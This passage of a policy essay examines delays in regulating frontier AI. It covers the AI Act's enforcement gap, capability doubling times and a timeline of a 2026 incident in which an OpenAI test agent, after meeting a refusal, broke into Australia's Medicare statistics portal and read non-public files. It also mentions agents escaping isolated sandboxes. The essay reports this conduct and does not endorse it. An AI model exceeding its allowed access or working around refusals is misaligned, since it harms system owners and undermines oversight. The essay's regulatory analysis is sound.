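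For a regulator of frontier AI, the thing being measured also grows during the delay. If a capability doubles every *T* months and the loop takes *L* months to respond, then by the time of the correction the capability has grown by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup>.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, so *L* is 12. If *T* is 4, the factor is 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8. If models could do one-hour tasks when the duties began, their successors would be able to do eight-hour tasks by the time the Commission could enforce them. Because *L* is in the exponent, halving the gap to six months would have cut the factor to about 2.8.

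*T* is very uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, against about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated about four months. The factor for the AI Act is 16 if *T* is 3 months, but 3.3 if *T* is 7 months. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it can't confirm the doubling time for much of the year in question.

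These figures measure the length of the tasks that models can complete, and an eightfold increase in length doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous. Companies also had to obey the Act throughout the year, and both they and the AI Office needed time to prepare, so the year wasn't entirely lost. But the calculation means that a delay that would hardly matter for arsenic can matter a great deal for frontier AI.

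### An agent in a Medicare portal

An Australian incident left an unusually complete record of how one signal moved through a regulatory regime. In June 2026, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent got into the website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and read files that weren't public. The dates in the table come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

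| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach while reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, rate its impact "low" and take the portal offline | 88 |
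| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review | 144 |

The slowest handover was from the company to the state. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach, and OpenAI didn't tell the agency for the first 83. The agency then took five days, including a weekend, to take it offline. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI told the government it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". No law set a deadline. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI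 and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that telling anyone was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a duty to report.

The government probably couldn't have found the breach on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the October hearing that it might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. By then OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations worldwide and was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its own records for similar incidents. A year of searching at that rate would cost roughly twice the annual budget of the UK AI Security Institute.

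The agency's staff also treated the signal as a cybersecurity report, although it mattered more as evidence about AI. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox where the public can send cybersecurity tips. As a cybersecurity incident it was minor, because the portal was old and held no patient records. It was much more serious as evidence about AI, because an agent looking for statistics had met a refusal and then broken into a government server. When a minister's adviser asked whether the AI Safety Institute knew, the agency's security chief said no, because the initial work had been on the "cyber incident perspective". He was doing his own job well, but the institute responsible for judging what the incident showed about AI heard nothing for nine days.

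The police may never have received the signal. The government said in September that its taskforce would consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report carried by HeadTopics, the federal police later told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

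Changing the law takes longer than switching off a portal. Albanese says the new rules will include mandatory reporting, but the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) only recommends that the government "consider" it. The government hasn't published the review itself. It also plans to explore a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. It will introduce its bill in 2027, at least six months after the breach, and parliament will then have to pass it. For a six-month delay, the formula gives a factor of about 3 if *T* is 4.

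Australia intends to join the detector to the effector, since its planned regulator would both evaluate models and penalise companies. Another recommendation would partly separate them by protecting companies that report incidents promptly. The protection would resemble Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. It would encourage companies to report by keeping some reports from the people who impose penalties. Both ideas are sensible, but the bill will have to settle which reports the regulator may use to penalise companies.

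### Why procedure is slow, and where it could be faster

Some delay protects those accused of wrongdoing. Before the Commission fines a developer, it has to tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The case of the Dutch parents wrongly accused of benefit fraud is a reason for officials not to skip that stage.

Early accounts are also often wrong. In September, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A later Information Age timeline describes the agent trying and failing to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Officials would have missed this if they had closed the matter based on the first account.

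But these are reasons to take care over penalties and final conclusions. They don't justify waiting a month to send a warning, because a mistaken warning does little damage. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information".

*Standing powers* can shorten the loop when somebody has to act before the facts are settled. A legislature decides in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and the full procedure comes afterwards. In January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 aircraft. It did so long before the investigation was finished, and let the aircraft fly again as airlines inspected them. An AI law could similarly let a regulator stop one kind of test for two weeks on preliminary evidence. The order would lapse unless the regulator justified it. Officials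 would sometimes stop a harmless test, so the order should be short and a court should be able to lift it.

### Learning under the AI Act

Regulators and companies can also save time by working on a problem together before the product is on sale. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company develops or tests a system under a regulator's supervision and gets advice as it goes. This is unrelated to the isolated computers, also called sandboxes, from which OpenAI's agents escaped. The AI Act requires every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox.

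Deckenbrunnen and colleagues use sandboxes to make a broader argument about how the AI Act can correct itself. They borrow the sociologist James Coleman's "bathtub" diagram, named for its shape. Requirements flow down from the Commission to the companies that have to meet them, and evidence about what works flows back up. In between are the AI Office, national authorities and standards bodies, which translate the law on its way down and collect experience on its way up. Several of them do both, including the AI Office, which enforces rules, gives advice, helps write standards and reports to the Commission.

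This adds a second loop, which corrects the standard itself, to the usual one that corrects companies that depart from it. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues are also more hopeful about handovers than Teubner is. When a lawyer and an engineer disagree about what a vague requirement means for a particular test, their argument can produce knowledge that neither had before. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues therefore claim that some legal uncertainty is necessary, because officials who fix the details too early lose the chance to learn from people trying to apply the requirements. Legal certainty remains the long-term aim.

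They acknowledge the drawbacks, citing surveys in which uncertainty made companies hesitate to invest and left them unevenly prepared. Their argument is also conceptual, and they don't measure how fast this learning happens. Speed is the difficulty for frontier AI. If it took two years for experience in a sandbox to lead to an amended rule, the formula with *T* at 4 would give a factor of 64.

Sandboxes also suit this problem less well than they suit a hospital's diagnostic software. National authorities mostly run them, while the AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models. A sandbox helps a company that has a product and wants advice on it. The Medicare agent was doing an internal test in California, and nobody at OpenAI had seen anything to seek advice about.
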